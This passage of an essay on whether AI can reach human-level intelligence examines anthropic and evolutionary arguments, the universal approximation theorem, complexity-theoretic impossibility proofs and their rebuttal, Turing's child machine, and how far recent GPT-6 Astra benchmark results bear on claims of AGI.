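The problem-difficulty version depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution, which we can't learn from evolution alone. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Both versions also assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce, and our existence is poor evidence for that.

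### Why people would find that they had evolved either way

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and the people there would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an *observation selection effect*, because nobody is there to observe the planets where intelligence didn't evolve.

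Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers there are. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so seeing your number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.
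- **The self-indication assumption** adds that your existence is itself evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing it makes the two equally likely, because ten people are in the first ten rooms either way.

People who accept the self-indication assumption should be almost certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, because an easier process would produce vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even evidence favoring extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. Such confidence from so little observation is a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one.

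Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer how hard it was for humans to evolve from the fact that they did. The useful evidence comes from things that didn't have to happen for humans to exist, such as other animals becoming intelligent. For example, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently of our ancestors, and an untrained crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal isn't extremely hard.

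These animals tell us less about the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, or about the last stretch from a crow's abilities to a person's. The timing of evolution gives some evidence about that last stretch. Suppose human evolution required *n* hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* then grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would have succeeded as early as ours is

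(4.5 / 5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.22,

or about a fifth. With fifty hard steps, it would be about one in 55,000. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

This evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve. Octopuses, crows and people could all depend on some obscure feature that their wormlike common ancestor had only by extraordinary luck.

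### The cost of repeating evolution

The evolutionary-algorithms version also needs a computer that can do as much searching as evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost by counting neurons, because testing an artificial animal would require running its brain:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons.
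2. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵.
3. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years. To repeat that history in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than real time.
4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations a second, depending on the detail.

They put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although multiplying their underlying figures gives a low end nearer 10³⁴. The largest AI clusters perform around 10²¹, so even 10³¹ would take ten billion of them.

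Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection drove things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and selection often worked against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy and take longer to mature. Engineers could start with working artificial neurons and select directly for reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵ for all anyone knows. One of today's clusters could repeat evolution within a year even on the highest estimate if the saving were the largest of these, but would fall far short even on the lowest estimate if it were the smallest. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the method is practical.

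### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Most AI developers search for programs by training neural networks instead. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples.

People who expect this to produce general intelligence sometimes cite the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any margin of error. The theorem guarantees that some network of the form

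*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*A* · *x* + *b*)

stays within that margin of *f* for every input in the set. Here *A*, *b* and *C* hold the weights, and σ is a fixed curve, such as an S-shaped one, that isn't a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, then some network can reproduce it as accurately as we like.

Like the birthday proof, this is only an existence result. Such a network exists because an S-shaped step up followed by a step down makes a bar, and a row of bars can trace any curve, as in a bar chart. If the curve runs from 0 to 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, 50 bars are enough to stay within 0.01 of it. But with a hundred inputs, the same method needs at least 50¹⁰⁰ bars, or about 10¹⁷⁰. The theorem gives no reason to think that a network of practical size would be enough, or that training would find the right weights.

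Landgrebe and Smith rightly make the same point about training. They also object that the theorem applies only to a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas human behaviour keeps changing. This objection is weaker, because a person's whole history can count as part of the input, and a lifetime of experience is finite. But including that history makes the number of possible inputs enormous, so the theorem is even less useful as a guide to building anything.

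They give another reason to doubt that training will work. A network's average error on past examples reliably predicts its error on new ones only if both come from the same unchanging source. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later. That is true, but a method can work without a guarantee. Everything people know also comes from the past, through their own experience or their ancestors' evolution, yet people cope with new situations.

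### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further and offer a mathematical proof that the search will fail in practice. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they are not attacking premise 3. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her problem is as follows:

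- **Given:** a limit *K* on the length of the program, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- **Task:** find a program no longer than *K* that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than guessing would. She only has to succeed with some noticeable probability.

For example, if 5 of 100 possible replies are appropriate in each situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia needs to do only a little better. The margin over guessing must be "noticeable", which means at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not exponentially fast.

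The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no short program does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no efficient method can solve every case, under an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept.

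Now suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. This would efficiently solve a problem that has no efficient solution, so her learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people make in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until somebody tests it properly.

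Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof let *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones in which a cryptographic function has scrambled the answers. They have therefore proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known for decades. Human behaviour isn't an arbitrary pattern, since people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

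Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which a computer obviously can, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people. He also rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's problem is easier than the one real engineers face. She has better data, but her method has to work on any distribution, while theirs only has to work on data about people.

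To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it, in particular, is hard. The fact that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling ones, may not be enough, because people do long calculations on paper, and learning becomes much easier if the data include their working. The repaired proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, because a method with the right bias can succeed on one kind of data even if it fails on most others.

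Guerzhoy's reply is correct, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. Two facts also don't fit van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. Language models predict what people will write next far better than guessing would, including in long documents, though van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. Children also learn to talk and behave like other people within a few years, from samples of what those around them say and do. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is running an efficient method for learning human behaviour.

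### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed using this fact about children in 1950. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could write a program for the imitation game, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought a faster method seemed desirable, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

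Turing's plan to write a child program and then teach it involves two searches. Teaching is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. The other search is for a child program worth teaching, and Turing compared it to evolution. The program's structure corresponds to an animal's genes, changes to the program correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected this search to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it, instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

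Turing's plan depends on how much of a mind is there at birth. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If evolution had instead built a great deal into the brain, engineers would have to rediscover it all, and Shulman and Bostrom's enormous figures would be more relevant. In Guerzhoy's terms, Turing was betting that a simple program could have the right inductive bias.

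Turing also saw that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because each one conveys very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He wanted other ways to communicate with the machine, such as instructions in a language it could follow. Developers of language models instead first train a network to predict the next word of existing text, which provides a correction at every word, and use rewards mainly afterwards.

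Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook was a good guess, since these networks begin with random weights and few built-in rules about the world. He was much less accurate about the education, which he assumed would take about as much work as a human child's. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 150 million words, but developers train large language models on more than ten trillion. That is tens of thousands of times as many words, although a child also learns from sight, touch and movement.

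Training on text also let developers avoid the computing needed to repeat evolution. People wrote nearly all of that text, and it records much of what human intelligence has worked out. A cluster doing 10²¹ operations a second does at least ten billion times less computing in a year than Shulman and Bostrom estimate for evolution, but its training starts from what evolved minds have already produced.

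### What trained systems can do

Nobody built these systems by simulating a brain, so their abilities don't depend on premise 3. Building them showed both that programs with these abilities are possible and how to make them.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test. The society, a research organisation, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. Its main figures include:

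| Test | What the AI has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |

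Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. Hardly anyone could get 57% on an expert exam covering every subject, while a competent office worker might score above 72.6% on a test of operating a computer.

No test of general intelligence is widely accepted, as the AGI Society acknowledges, and researchers have not tried many of the proposed tests on Astra. The society relies on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs that people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

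ARC-AGI-3 is the most informative of the tests in the table because it measures how well a system learns something new and includes a direct comparison with people. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the games first, and that people can solve all of them. In its best-performing setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

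Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran the test in two ways. In the standard version, the model could keep only its written notes between moves, and it scored 62.7%. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9%. The second version seems the fairer comparison with a person, who doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do well under the standard conditions. It also doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

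Newer systems have done better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, the best competition entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before.

### Whether the scores mean anything

Landgrebe and Smith argue that scores like these are poor evidence of ability, mainly because of *contamination*, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. One study they cite found that some models could fill in an incorrect option that the researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question.

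Landgrebe and Smith's best example is SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models had scored above 70% on this test, but only about 23% on a version that used private code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the private version was also harder, so memorization explains only part of the difference.

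They also cite *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some developers privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result.

Some of these problems make models look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which made the model's score too low.

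Contamination also can't explain a correct answer that nobody knew before. No model could have been trained on the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, because nobody had written it. Landgrebe and Smith say that confident prose can mislead human and AI judges, but it doesn't affect a proof checker's result. A second example of a new answer may be OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of Astra's release. A more capable unreleased model produced it, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it, but the AGI Society noted that it was still subject to independent scrutiny.

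Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with unseen material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training, though they concede that bad benchmarks don't prove that AGI is impossible. The Unique Games proof is strong evidence against that prediction, and so are the results on ARC-AGI-3, whose test games ARC Prize had not published. But mathematics and puzzle games have fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is about open-ended situations, where the rules and even the goal may change. New proofs therefore don't show that a machine can, for example, run a business.

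### What people can still do better

Reliability over long tasks is one clear gap. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours with a 50% chance of success, but only for about 70 minutes with an 80% chance. Few employers would accept a 20% failure rate from a person on jobs that take little more than an hour.

Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave uncritically, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many shops run by people also lose money, so a single case doesn't prove much, but running a shop is the kind of open-ended work, requiring everyday judgement, in which Landgrebe and Smith would expect machines to fail.

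People also keep learning for years from what happens to them. In *A Definition of AGI*, a framework that scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Long-term memory was a particular weakness. Astra has a similar limitation. It invented a compact notation for the ARC games but, according to Huxiu, discarded it after each task. This gap is closing. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ou reports that three newer models improved substantially over ten attempts at a board game, almost as much as people did. However, that test was much shorter than the years people spend learning in a job.

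Some experts doubt the claims about AGI for less specific reasons. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but a machine could have a few odd failures and still be about as good as a person overall.

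Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, as saying that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. However, AI systems have now produced original work in mathematics that no person had managed. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would also already be at human level in the sense used here.

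On this evidence, existing systems match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming puzzles and learning small, well-defined games. They don't yet match a competent adult at doing a varied job for months without supervision. They are also behind people in physical skills, but the existence-proof argument is only about intellectual tasks.

### What the existence of humans still adds

Computers can already do research mathematics and hold a conversation, so the existence-proof argument is no longer needed to show that these are possible. It is still useful for abilities that machines lack, such as running a shop sensibly or learning a profession over ten years. People do these things, and together with premises 3 and 4, that is a reason to think that some program could.

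The argument can also show that the present way of building AI isn't the only one possible. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher whom Musser quotes, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing to answer simple questions. People show that a physical system can learn to think from a few hundred million words. If premise 3 is true, software can too, because an accurate simulation of a child's brain would need no more teaching than the child.

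The brain's energy efficiency doesn't carry over to computers in the same way. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through one of its games would cost less than a tenth of a cent, whereas running Astra on the whole set cost over $17,000. But premise 3 would still be true even if a computer used millions of times more power than the brain it simulated. Human efficiency shows what living tissue can do with 20 watts, and engineers would need separate evidence to conclude that digital chips could do the same.
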